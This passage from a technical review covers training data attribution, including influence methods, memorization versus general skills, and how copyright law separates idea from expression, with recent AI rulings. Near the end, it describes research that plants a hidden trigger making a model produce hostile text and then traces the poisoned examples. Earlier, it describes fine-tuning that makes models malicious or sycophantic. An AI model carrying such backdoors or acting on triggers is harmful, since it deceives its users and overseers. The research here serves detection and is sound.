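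These net figures combine larger changes in both directions. The full Wikipedia model got 659 of the 3,221 facts right. The filtered model got 398 of those right and 261 wrong, but it also got 158 right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to interference between answers. If "Warsaw" is removed from the training data, for example, it no longer competes with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

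About 60% of the known facts therefore survived. Some may have survived because the filter missed an unusual name for an entity. The model may have guessed others from general tendencies, since it only had to pick the right answer from a list of 5 to 60 candidates. Such correct guesses would not show that the model had stored the fact.

The sentences with the most influence on facts support the same conclusion. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% had no finite verb, and most of these just named a correct entity, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues scale all gradients to the same length, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short sentence, so the method may have produced some of these results. Other top sentences contained the relation but not the right answer, such as a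 sentence about the capital of Germany for a question about another country's capital.

A precision of 26% is still far above chance, because sentences that mention both entities of a fact are usually a tiny share of the 5 million searched. Influence retrieves text that states the fact, along with a larger amount of text that makes the answer more familiar, much as TrackStar did in an 8-billion-parameter model.

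In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used larger models, the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, whose developers released its training data and saved checkpoints. They went back to an early checkpoint, replaced some of the documents that came next, and repeated 150 to 500 steps of training. They then tested the retrained model on facts that the original model had first answered correctly at the end of those steps.

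Replacing every document that mentioned both entities lowered accuracy on these facts, but it remained 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. To stop the models from learning the facts entirely, the researchers had to replace every document that mentioned either entity. These made up 17 to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5 to 4.7% for those that mentioned both. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the loss. But the models had already trained on earlier documents, some of which probably stated the same facts, and this may explain part of the accuracy that remained after the smaller replacement.

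Weaknesses in the influence methods may also explain part of the poor recovery of facts. Yu and colleagues taught a model invented rules for sorting objects into queues. With the usual loss, the highest scores within a relevant document went to the names of objects rather than the word for the right queue, and one such document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With their alternative loss, it ranked 12th. In their retraining test, deleting the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy on real facts by 30% with the usual scoring, and by 46% when they used the alternative loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Sindlinger and colleagues used the usual loss, so they may have missed some of the sentences that mattered. This would not explain why so many facts survived the filter, which did not depend on influence scores.

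### Arithmetic on problems the model has never seen

Grammar and facts both come from natural text, where researchers can't be sure that they have found every relevant sentence. Lee and colleagues avoided this by generating the arithmetic themselves. Half of their training data was web text and the other half consisted of equal amounts of four types of arithmetic:

- Worked examples set out a problem and its solution in labelled steps, such as starting with 17, multiplying by 2 to get 34 and adding 6 to get 40.
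- Verbal procedures describe the same kind of calculation in sentences.
- Code traces write it as lines of a program.
- Primitive facts are single sums that do not follow from one another, such as 88 × 2 = 176 and 412 + 6 = 418.

The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test had 200 problems of the missing kind, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3 to get 156, so a model could not have memorized a complete solution to any of them. The main model, with 152 million parameters, solved all 200 by a third of the way through training. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of them.

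To see which type of data the skill depended on, Lee and colleagues went back to the point where the model could solve 17 of the 200 problems. They deleted 3,200 blocks from a set of 25,600, each 512 tokens long, and trained the model further on the rest. They repeated each deletion with three random seeds.

| Deleted blocks | Average number correct out of 200 |
|---|---|
| All worked examples | 0 |
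| All primitive facts | 126 |
| All code traces | 139 |
| All verbal procedures | 144 |
| Random blocks | 148 |
| A quarter of the web text | 163 |

Without worked examples, the model could no longer solve even the few problems it had solved before. The format could be part of the reason, because only the worked examples used the test's layout. A model that could still add and multiply in another layout would also score zero.

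In other tests, accuracy depended heavily on the format of the question. On the same simple problems, models trained on arithmetic scored up to 99% in formats close to their training data and at most 2% in ordinary English. Most models' accuracy also fell to almost zero on numbers larger than those in training. The models had learned a procedure that works on new problems, so it is a general skill, but it is mostly limited to formats and number sizes close to those in training.

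The effect of deleting primitive facts is smaller but less ambiguous. These sums shared neither the test format nor the chaining of steps, yet the model solved 22 fewer problems after losing them than after random deletion. The skill therefore depended partly on practice with single operations. We can learn little from the gain after deleting web text, because the deletion also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%.

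### Accurate scores over short stretches of training

Lee and colleagues also used the LDS to test how well MAGIC, the method that works backward through training, predicts the effects of removing data.

The method failed over a full training run. The calculation works backward through training and multiplies the size of the gradient by about 1.004 to 1.005 at each step. Over 30,518 steps, the gradient grows by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, which is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, and 45% of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the size of the gradient at each step made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, and neither differed significantly from zero.

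The method worked well over 100 steps. Lee and colleagues applied it to four 100-step stretches of the main model's training, starting when the model could solve 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the 200 problems. The LDS was 0.99 in three of them and 0.86 in the one that began as the skill was appearing. In a smaller model with 86 million parameters, the LDS fell to −0.08 when they extended the stretch to 400 steps.

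Each short stretch covers only a small part of learning, and in the stretches checked, the number of correct answers changed by only a few problems. The scores therefore explain gradual changes in the loss, while the larger rise in accuracy happens over a longer period.

Attribution scores for one phase of training also can't account for what the model learned beforehand. Lee and colleagues trained one model on code and another on web text, neither of which contained arithmetic, and then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model trained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the one trained on web text solved 26. Attribution was accurate for short stretches of the arithmetic phase in both models, with a linear datamodeling score (LDS) above 0.99, but scores for that phase can't measure how much the earlier code helped. This is a problem for tracing reasoning skills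 in larger models, where Ruis and colleagues found that code was unusually influential but could not tell why.

A simpler method shows why researchers need to check attribution by retraining. Lee and colleagues compared each block's gradient with the gradient of the test problems at a single checkpoint. The resulting scores had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21, so they predicted the effects of retraining poorly. Someone who had read only the top-ranked blocks might still have trusted the scores, because ranking arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful looks sensible.

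### Groups are reproducible, single examples are not

The accurate scores from short stretches applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the batch size, the optimizer or another training setting and scored the same blocks again, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from different random seeds agreed no better. The most influential 5% of blocks in one run overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance.

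The pattern by type of data did carry over. Worked examples and primitive facts were consistently over-represented among the most influential blocks, usually at more than twice their share of the data while the skill was developing. Web text was under-represented. The four types of arithmetic ranked in the same order by over-representation in the main model as by the harm from deleting them, but with only four types, the chance of a match by luck is 1 in 24.

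Worked examples and primitive facts were over-represented to a similar degree among the most harmful blocks, and their average scores were close to zero. Finding which types of data the skill needed required deleting data, because the scores showed only which types it was sensitive to. Ruis and colleagues' finding that code is common at both ends of the ranking may have a similar explanation.

Both results make sense if a model can learn the same thing from many blocks. Small differences in the weights and data order then determine which block helps most in a given run, but the model needs blocks of that type in every run. A ranking of single blocks can therefore be correct for one model without showing how models in general acquire the skill.

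Other researchers have faced the same instability. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs of a small GPT-2 model to measure the effect of leaving out each of just 50 text sequences, because it averaged over 50 random seeds to reduce noise. *f-INE* (2025) presents a method designed for this problem, whose scores varied 64% less between training runs, on average, than those of an established method called LESS.

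Dai and colleagues' results are also about groups. Deleting 60,000 sentences had a consistent effect in all five models, but this does not show that any one sentence mattered. Influence within the group was uneven. For agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun, deleting only the top 20,000 sentences caused an additional loss of 5.4 points, compared with 8.6 for all 60,000. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single random seed, so the top ten sentences for a query might well differ in another run. Their findings about what kinds of sentence rank highly are probably more reliable.

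The studies give good evidence that influence methods can find the training examples that support a skill if researchers look at groups of examples. They give less support to the idea that facts, unlike skills, depend on a few identifiable sources. In these experiments, models often retained a fact when trained without the sentences that mention both of its entities, but largely lost some grammatical patterns when trained without examples of them. The concentration of influence in a few examples would then be a poor guide to whether an output reflects a skill or a fact. None of the three studies included long passages that the model could recite, which are the clearest kind of stored content, so they do not show how the same methods would score such passages.

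People also defined the groups, rather than deriving them from the scores. Lee and colleagues knew the type of every arithmetic block because they had generated it, and the grammar studies relied on filters that linguists or programmers had written. Dai and colleagues' method comes closest to discovering a group, since their filter specifies only what to leave out. When they clustered the 15 rules by how much indirect evidence the rules shared, three of the five categories with more than one rule formed separate clusters, including subject-verb agreement.

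### From small models to large ones

All three studies used models with a tiny fraction of the parameters and training data of current commercial systems. Dai and colleagues cite research suggesting that training data affects small and large models in similar ways. They also note that Grosse and colleagues found that queries and influential text shared less wording in larger models, so the sentences that support a grammatical rule might look different in a large model.

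Facts may become even harder to isolate as the training data grows. When Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on 1.3 billion tokens of openly licensed text, filtering lowered its accuracy on facts by 9.1 points, compared with 3.7 points for a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The second model was also larger and was tested on more facts, so the amount of data may not be the only reason for the difference. But a larger collection of text usually gives a model more ways to infer the same answer indirectly.

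The main obstacle to finding out is the computing time required. Dai and colleagues used about 190 GPU-hours to calculate influence scores and about 5,700 to train the models, most of which they needed only to check those scores. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated only a short stretch of training, which makes such checks possible for a model with 7 billion parameters, but whatever the model learned before that stretch stays in its weights.

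## Looking for the difference inside the model

Retraining shows how a model's outputs change when data is missing, but not how the model produces those outputs. If a model recites a licence in one way and works out a sum in another, the difference might be visible in its weights or in the intermediate results it computes. Researchers have looked in both places, and some have traced what they found back to the training data.

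Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which later layers use. A linear probe is a classifier that learns to detect a property of a text, such as flattery, from a weighted sum of activations. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once, so that each one is easier to interpret.

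### Influence on a concept

An ordinary influence query can favor documents that merely share incidental wording with the output. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output with a direction v, which comes from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. If a(x) stands for the activations that an input x produces at a chosen layer, the strength of the concept is f(x) = v · a(x). The influence of a training example z on the concept is then

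−∇f(x) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

A positive value means that more training on z would strengthen the concept. The query side of the formula no longer includes the probability of particular words, so a document can't score highly just by making those words more likely. Wording still has some effect, because the activations depend on the text x.

Kowal and colleagues compared the ordinary method with Concept Influence on one violent answer about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. They grouped the training examples by sparse autoencoder features. The most influential features included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences under the ordinary method, and historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality under Concept Influence.

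Kowal and colleagues also checked the scores by retraining. They fine-tuned two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty solutions to mathematics problems. Training on such narrow data can make a model give malicious or flattering answers to unrelated questions. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the top ones and fine-tuned again. Another language model then rated the answers for "evil" or sycophancy on a scale of 0 to 100.

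For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence predicted the effect of removing data better than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. Training only on the 10 to 20% of examples with the highest influence scores could make the model more malicious than training on the full dataset. Training on all the insecure code data gave an evil score of about 1, while training on a subset chosen by influence gave a score about ten times as high.

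The calculation becomes much cheaper if it ignores the curvature and the way that weights connect one input's activations to another's. One simplified method, projection difference, subtracts the activations for the model's own answer from those for the training answer and measures how far the result points along v. An even simpler one, the vector filter, uses only the training answer:

score of z = v · a(z)

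The vector filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, about 20 times faster than Concept Influence, which took 1,170 seconds and also needs a separate curvature calculation. Projection difference took 142 seconds. The vector filter also gave the best result of all the methods on real assistant conversations. Qwen2-7B fine-tuned on the 5% of conversations that the filter rated safest followed instructions as well as when trained on the full dataset, and its evil score was 0.8 instead of 2.3.

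However, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among the faulty mathematics solutions. Training on a wrong sum can make a model malicious even though the sum doesn't look malicious. Because the filter doesn't use gradients, it measures only the content that the model represents in a text, which is closer to measuring content overlap than the text's effect on the model.

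### Concepts in images

*Concept Influence* was not the first work to attribute concepts. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had already applied TRAK to the predictions of a linear probe. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, developed a version for diffusion models. For a pencil drawing of the cartoon character Pikachu, ordinary attribution tends to return other pencil drawings. To isolate the character, Park and colleagues compare the noise that the model predicts in an unfinished image x under two prompts:

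ε(x, "pencil drawing of Pikachu") − ε(x, "pencil drawing")

They build a loss from this difference and use its gradient in the influence formula instead of the whole image's gradient. They also replace the usual training loss with one that measures a pull toward a particular training image.

In one test of Concept-TRAK, a model trained on red and blue shapes, but no red triangles, was asked to generate red triangles. Of the ten training images that Concept-TRAK ranked highest for shape, 80% on average were triangles, and 90% of those it ranked highest for color were red. DAS and D-TRAK, which attribute the whole image, returned only triangles, none of them red. Combining color and shape in a new way is a general skill, but the color and the shape each still had identifiable sources.

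These figures show whether the retrieved images contain the concept, not whether the model depended on them. Park and colleagues consider the LDS unsuitable for attributing a concept. In another test, they taught the image generator Stable Diffusion a new word from a few example images, then searched for those examples among 100,000 other images. In a sample of 48 cases, Concept-TRAK's recall in the top ten was 0.955, compared with 0.04 for TRAK. But the model's weights stayed frozen while it learned the word, so the test can't show how well the scores predict the effect of removing images from the model's training data.

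### Tracing an attention head to its data

A researcher can also ask which data formed a particular component of a model. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied induction heads, which sit in the attention layers and continue repeated patterns. If "Zorald Pfaff" appears in a text and "Zorald" appears again later, an induction head makes "Pfaff" more probable. It does this for any pair of tokens, including pairs absent from the training data, so it implements a simple general skill.

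Chen and colleagues restrict the influence formula to the head's own weights, and replace the query's loss with a score s for how well the head continues patterns:

−∇s · H⁻¹∇L(z), with all gradients and the curvature taken over the head's weights only

The highest-ranked text was extremely repetitive. It included XML and LaTeX markup and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". In the smallest model studied, the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence.

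To test the influence scores, the researchers retrained four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters over the period in which induction heads form. Deleting the most influential samples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Doing either to random samples had almost no effect. Yet the heads reached similar final scores whether the influential samples were deleted or duplicated. A head also continued to develop when the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the samples in part of this period.

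The experiment shows that the few most influential samples mainly determined how fast the induction head's skill developed, and that other text could teach it too. Judging by concentration alone would therefore make the head seem more dependent on a small part of the data than it was. How widely the samples' influence spread was a better sign of a general skill. Samples chosen for one induction head affected other induction heads about ten times as much as they affected heads of other kinds.

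Chen and colleagues knew what induction heads do before they traced them to training data. The method finds the data that shaped a chosen component, but someone has to establish separately whether that component implements a skill. The formula also leaves out indirect effects, such as those of data that shaped an earlier component the head depends on.

### Why memorized text looks both sharp and flat

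Researchers can look for the difference in the curvature of the loss without first choosing a concept or a component. Earlier research found that the loss on a memorized example is sharply curved. Reproducing exact wording depends on precise weights, so a small change in them can cause errors. Sule and colleagues likewise found that when memorization began in diffusion models, the curvature over an image's pixels was higher for copied images than for others.

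Merullo and colleagues found that recitation depends on directions in which the loss is nearly flat, which seems to contradict this. Their result differs because they averaged the curvature over many texts. Suppose that, out of 1,000 texts, one memorized text has a curvature of 50 along a direction that no other text uses, and every text has a curvature of 1 along a direction that serves a shared skill. For the memorized text alone, the private direction is 50 times as sharp as the shared one. Averaged over all the texts, the curvature is only 50/1,000 = 0.05 along the private direction but still 1 along the shared one.

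Merullo and colleagues based their weight edit of OLMo 2 7B on this reversal:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and used K-FAC to estimate the curvature of the loss for each weight matrix W.
2. They rewrote W as a sum of components, Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ. Here uᵢ is a direction in the gradients at the matrix's output, vⱼ is a direction in its input signals, and Cᵢⱼ is the component's size.
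3. They ranked the components by curvature, which K-FAC estimates as λᵢμⱼ, the strength of the gradients along uᵢ multiplied by the strength of the signals along vⱼ.
4. They kept the highest-ranked components until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

They applied this to two of the three multilayer perceptron matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. The share of passages that the model completed exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for memorized training text and from 99.9% to 16.1% for historical quotations.

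The edit hurt arithmetic and factual recall much less than recitation, and logical reasoning hardly at all. When a factual question came with a source text, accuracy stayed at 93 to 99% of its earlier level, so the edited model could still use facts from a text that it could no longer recall. Recall accuracy fell most on rare types of fact. It fell by 78% for the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed for countries' largest cities.

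### What the losses in arithmetic mean

A procedure for addition that works for any pair of numbers could still have low average curvature, because most web pages contain no calculations and so don't use its weights. The edit would then damage the procedure along with the memorized passages. Merullo and colleagues found that simple sums activated the low-curvature components much as memorized text did, which is equally consistent with a general procedure of this kind and with memorized sums.

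General damage may also account for part of the loss. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. A calculation fails if a single digit is wrong, so slight damage could show up in calculations first. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the damage was quite selective. On a difficult multi-subject exam, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%.

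The curvature therefore separates widely used weights from narrowly used ones, and narrowly used weights can hold things other than stored content. Counterfactual memorization has a similar limitation, since it separates rare information from common information. The results for facts also suggest that commonly repeated content can survive the edit. If thousands of pages state a fact, they may all add to the curvature along the same directions, as examples of a skill do.

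### Neurons and directions

Other researchers have looked for neurons or directions that distinguish memorization from reasoning. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the two depend on "separable neural pathways", and that shifting the activations of selected neurons can steer a model toward one or the other. The evidence comes from only two types of task, addition and continuing patterns given in the prompt.

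Hong and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They identify linear features in a model's activations and argue that these switch the model between a reasoning mode and a memorization mode.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested part of this claim on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions. Nabi computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for the trivia questions from those for the mathematics problems. The position of each question's activations along that direction was alone enough to classify 99.75% of the questions correctly, so the separation itself replicated.

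It is less clear what the direction represents. In an earlier version of the test, question length alone was enough to classify 96.5% of the questions correctly. Nabi then matched the lengths more closely, which reduced this to about 65%, but a classifier given only which words each question contained still reached 96%. The direction may therefore detect the vocabulary of mathematics problems. The labels also describe the type of question, not how the model answers it, so a model that recalls 7 × 8 = 56 would still be answering a "reasoning" question.

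The direction also changed when the model went through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Nabi found that the directions before and after this training had an average cosine similarity of 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A direction recalculated after the training still separated the questions almost perfectly. Nabi did not test whether pushing activations along the direction makes a model reason or recall, so the result doesn't settle that part of Hong and colleagues' claim.

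Evidence from inside other models suggests that memorization and generalization are not cleanly separated. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied models that had memorized noisy training examples. They identified the connections behind memorization and those behind correct answers to new questions. The two sets overlapped substantially, and the connections needed for generalization appeared to be a subset of those needed for memorization. They conclude that models memorize by building on computations they already use to generalize. Their tasks and methods differed from those of the neuron study, so their result conflicts with that study but is not a failed replication of it.

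Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, also found memorization and general skills developing together. They tracked 64 passages that a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model could recite by the end of training. By step 10,000, the model ranked the correct next token first in more than 80% of positions in these passages. Its performance on a grammar test first levelled off at about the same time.

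They then zeroed the weights that had contributed most to learning the passages. Zeroing well under a thousandth of the model's weights stopped it from reciting them, while its loss on comparable text it had not memorized changed little. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop the recitation.

These results do not show that the passages are stored in that head. A component can be necessary for recitation because it retrieves text stored elsewhere. Most of the weights that Eichin and colleagues removed were in attention layers, whereas Merullo and colleagues stopped recitation in a different model by editing late multilayer perceptron layers. Eichin and colleagues also found that the learning of these passages was spread across the model, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how their edits affect other predictions.

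### Finding a boundary or choosing one

With Concept Influence, the researcher sets the boundary between general skills and stored content by choosing the direction v. A direction for arithmetic would identify documents that strengthened arithmetic, whether the model had calculated a particular answer or remembered it. A probe's direction also depends on the examples used to train it, and Nabi's results show that those examples can easily differ in vocabulary as well as in the property of interest.

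The curvature method assumes less, because Merullo and colleagues ranked the components without identifying the memorized texts in advance. The ranking still distinguished recitation from logical reasoning. But they chose which layers to edit, and how much curvature to keep, by trying different settings on known memorized passages. Recitation nearly disappeared while arithmetic mostly survived, and this large gap is partly a result of choosing settings that suppress recitation. A different cut-off could leave more of the memorized text or remove more of the arithmetic.

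The choice of data also matters. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, calculated the curvature of each layer in a small image classifier without the K-FAC approximation. The training data included 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the classifier could learn only by memorizing. When they kept only the 45 or so directions of highest curvature in the first layer, accuracy on real photographs stayed near its maximum, but the classifier got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, no cut-off separated accuracy on the photographs from accuracy on the noise images.

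In a second experiment, they gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. When they calculated the curvature from correctly labelled photographs alone, editing the whole model separated the general task from the memorized labels. When they included the wrongly labelled photographs, the separation broke down, although some individual layers still showed it. The method worked best when the researchers already knew which examples the model had memorized.

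In one experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a small story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a hidden trigger appeared. They then compared the internal features of different versions of the model to identify new ones, without using any knowledge of the trigger or the hostile text. Ranking training examples by their influence on these new features recovered the examples that had taught the behaviour, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. This approach required a version of the model from before that training. A researcher would still have to decide whether a new feature represents a skill or stored content, for instance by testing it on inputs unlike any in the training data.

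## How copyright law separates the layers of a work

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but anyone may use the idea itself. Judges have long had to make this distinction in cases about plays, maps and computer programs, and it is comparable to the one between a model's general skills and its stored content. When one work resembles another, a court has to decide which layers of the earlier work its author owns and whether the later author took any of them.

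### Copying and similarity

In the United States, a copyright owner who sues for infringement must prove that the defendant actually copied from the work. The owner must also prove substantial similarity, meaning that the alleged copy shares enough protected expression with the original.

Plaintiffs rarely have a witness to the copying, so they usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are alike in ways that suggest copying rather than coincidence. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a songwriter accused Cole Porter of taking several melodies. The federal appeals court for New York let musical experts help decide whether Porter had copied, but left ordinary listeners to judge whether any copying was unlawful.

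A plaintiff can prove copying and still lose a copyright case. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company had planted a few invented entries in its directory, and four of them appeared in a competitor's directory, which made the copying clear. The Supreme Court still found no infringement, because names and numbers in alphabetical order contain no original expression.

Conversely, a defendant who wrote a work independently does not infringe, however closely it matches the plaintiff's. Judge Learned Hand (1936), in *Sheldon et al. v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation et al*, imagined someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and by some magic composed it again. That person would be an author and could stop others from copying the new poem, though not from copying Keats's. Copying in fact therefore depends on where the defendant's text came from, and substantial similarity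 depends on what it contains.

### From the wording up to the idea

Under section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act, copyright does not extend to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", even when an original work describes it. The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), a dispute over a book explaining a new bookkeeping system. The Court held that others could use the system and print the forms it required, but could not copy the author's explanation.

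Plots are harder to divide than bookkeeping manuals. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, Hand (1930) compared a play, *Abie's Irish Rose*, with a film, *The Cohens and the Kellys*. In both, the children of a Jewish and an Irish family marry, the fathers quarrel, and a grandchild helps to reconcile them. The fathers in the play quarrel about religion, while the families in the film are already feuding and much of the plot concerns an inheritance.

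Hand observed that anyone can describe a play in a series of increasingly general patterns by leaving out more and more of what happens. The series begins with the full text and ends with a statement of the subject, or perhaps just the title. Protection has to stop somewhere in this series, because otherwise the playwright could prevent others from using the play's ideas. Hand concluded that the film shared only unprotected general patterns with the play, and the playwright lost.

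### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

Courts had to turn this idea into a procedure to decide software cases. Altai, a software company, sold a scheduling program that relied on a component called OSCAR to run on different operating systems. OSCAR 3.4 contained code copied from a competitor, Computer Associates. When Altai learned of this, it assigned programmers who had no access to the copied code to rewrite the affected parts, and released the result as OSCAR 3.5. A trial judge awarded Computer Associates $364,444 for the earlier version but found no infringement in the later one. Computer Associates appealed, arguing that OSCAR 3.5 still shared the structure of its program.

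Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc*, upheld the decision on OSCAR 3.5 and set out a test in three steps:

1. Abstraction: break the original program down into levels, from its overall purpose to its individual lines of code.
2. Filtration: at each level, remove ideas, anything that efficiency or outside requirements dictated, and anything taken from the public domain.
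3. Comparison: check whether the defendant copied any of what remains, and how important that part is to the whole program.

Suppose a baker writes a program that decides how many loaves to bake. A court might divide it up as follows.

| Level | The baker's program | Result of filtration |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecast how many loaves will sell tomorrow | Removed as an idea |
| Method | Average the sales on the last four days with the same weekday, then round up to full trays of 12 | Removed as a procedure |
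| Organization | Nine modules, including one that reads the till's files and one that adjusts the forecast for local gossip | The till module goes, because the till dictates its form; the rest may stay if the baker had real alternatives |
| Messages | "The rye is sulking. Bake six fewer." | Stays |
| Code | The exact lines | Mostly stays, except for a public-domain sorting routine and lines that almost any programmer would write |

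A competitor who copies the code infringes, but one who reads about the method in a magazine and writes a new program does not, even if both programs always recommend the same number of loaves. Translating the baker's program into another programming language is a harder case, because no line of code matches but the nine modules may still call one another in the same unusual order. The court would have to decide how much of that order remains after filtration and how much it matters to the program.

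Filtration can remove a lot from real software. The programmer Philip Greenspun gives as an example the only command that can send a page to a web browser through a standard library. Filtration also removes a program's use of a relational database if the large companies that buy such software expect one. Experts have much more room to argue about what counts as "widely accepted programming practices."

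The test is also hard to put into technical terms. Five computer scientists, including the expert the court appointed in *Altai*, discussed its complexity in a brief to another court. One of them explains in a treatise on Digital Law Online that the test's language is unfamiliar to the technical experts who have to help judges apply it.

### How much room the author had

Several related rules limit protection where an author had little choice. If there are only a few ways to express an idea, the expression "merges" with the idea, and copyright protects neither. The line in the baker's program that rounds up to a full tray is an example, since there are few sensible ways to write it.

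Stock elements, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*, are the characters, settings and events that are standard for a subject or genre. A fantasy novelist can't stop others from writing about dragons, disputed thrones or a cruel young king. But a particular set of characters with their own histories, going through a particular chain of events, can be protected expression.

Whatever remains may have thick protection, which covers close imitation as well as word-for-word copying, or thin protection, which covers only nearly identical copies. In *Mattel v. MGA* (2010), a dispute over fashion dolls, a federal appeals court in California explained the difference with two examples. A film about an alien attack has broad protection because there are countless ways to make one, while a painting of a red ball on a blank canvas has very little because there are only so many ways to paint it.

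### Does the choice of level decide the result?

Critics have long argued that judges can reach either result under these tests by choosing a different level of abstraction. *Abie's Irish Rose* and *The Cohens and the Kellys* are the same story when described as two families whose children marry, but they have little in common scene by scene. Nothing in either work marks the level at which protection should stop.

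Hand accepted most of this. Marquette University Law School's *Learned Hand* (2018) suggests that possibly no judge had more influence on copyright law in the 20th century. It quotes the best-known sentence in *Nichols*: "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." Hand answered that the line will seem arbitrary wherever a judge draws it, but that this does not excuse the judge from drawing it.

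Later courts narrowed the choice without removing it. Under *Altai*, a judge has to examine several levels and give a reason for excluding any element, so a similarity in purpose alone can't decide a case. Judges can also consider how much freedom the author had and how earlier cases treated similar works. They can still disagree, particularly about plots and program structures, which lie between the general idea and the exact wording, where the answer is much less clear than at either end.

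### AI summaries of news and novels

Two rulings by Judge Sidney Stein in New York show how the result can change with the type of work. In April 2025 Stein dismissed the Center for Investigative Reporting's claims that ChatGPT had infringed copyright by producing "abridgments" of news articles. The Center's case was proceeding alongside *New York Times v. Microsoft*. Stein found that a bulleted summary of an article was not substantially similar to it, because it reported facts in a different style, length and sentence structure. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), the dismissal was with prejudice, so the Center can't bring the same claims again in that court.

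In the second ruling, in October 2025, Stein allowed George R. R. Martin and other authors to proceed with their claims over ChatGPT's outputs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reported that Stein relied on two outputs about Martin's books, a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Stein considered actual copying adequately alleged, which left substantial similarity as the main issue.

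Stein applied the "more discerning observer" test, which courts in New York use for works that mix protected and unprotected elements. The test is whether the works still seem alike to someone who disregards the unprotected parts. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward* quotes the finding that the summary "conveys the overall tone and feel of the original work" by repeating its plot, characters and themes.

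The difference between the two rulings makes sense. A reporter doesn't own the events in an article, so a summary can leave out everything that copyright protects. Martin invented the events in *A Game of Thrones*, so a detailed summary can reproduce protected expression even if every sentence is new. But the Martin ruling is more convincing on the detailed sequence of events and the particular characters than on themes and general tone. Themes are normally ideas, and a general tone is hard to separate from the genre. A two-line description of noble families fighting over a throne should not meet the same test.

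News summaries may also infringe copyright. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon, of the same court, allowed publishers to pursue claims over summaries by Cohere, the company whose models Ruis and colleagues studied. She found it plausible that some of the summaries had copied expression as well as facts.

All three rulings came at the pleading stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. The Martin and Cohere rulings therefore do not establish that any summary infringed. The dismissal, however, means that those particular news summaries could not infringe even if the plaintiff's factual allegations were true.

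### Whether the model is itself a copy

These rulings concern what a model produces. Two European courts have ruled on whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work, and they reached different results within a week of each other.

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 on the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court considered them too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics and that this counted as reproduction under German copyright law, even though the lyrics existed only as numerical values spread across the weights. The court also held that the exception for text and data mining did not cover such memorization. OpenAI could appeal the judgment.

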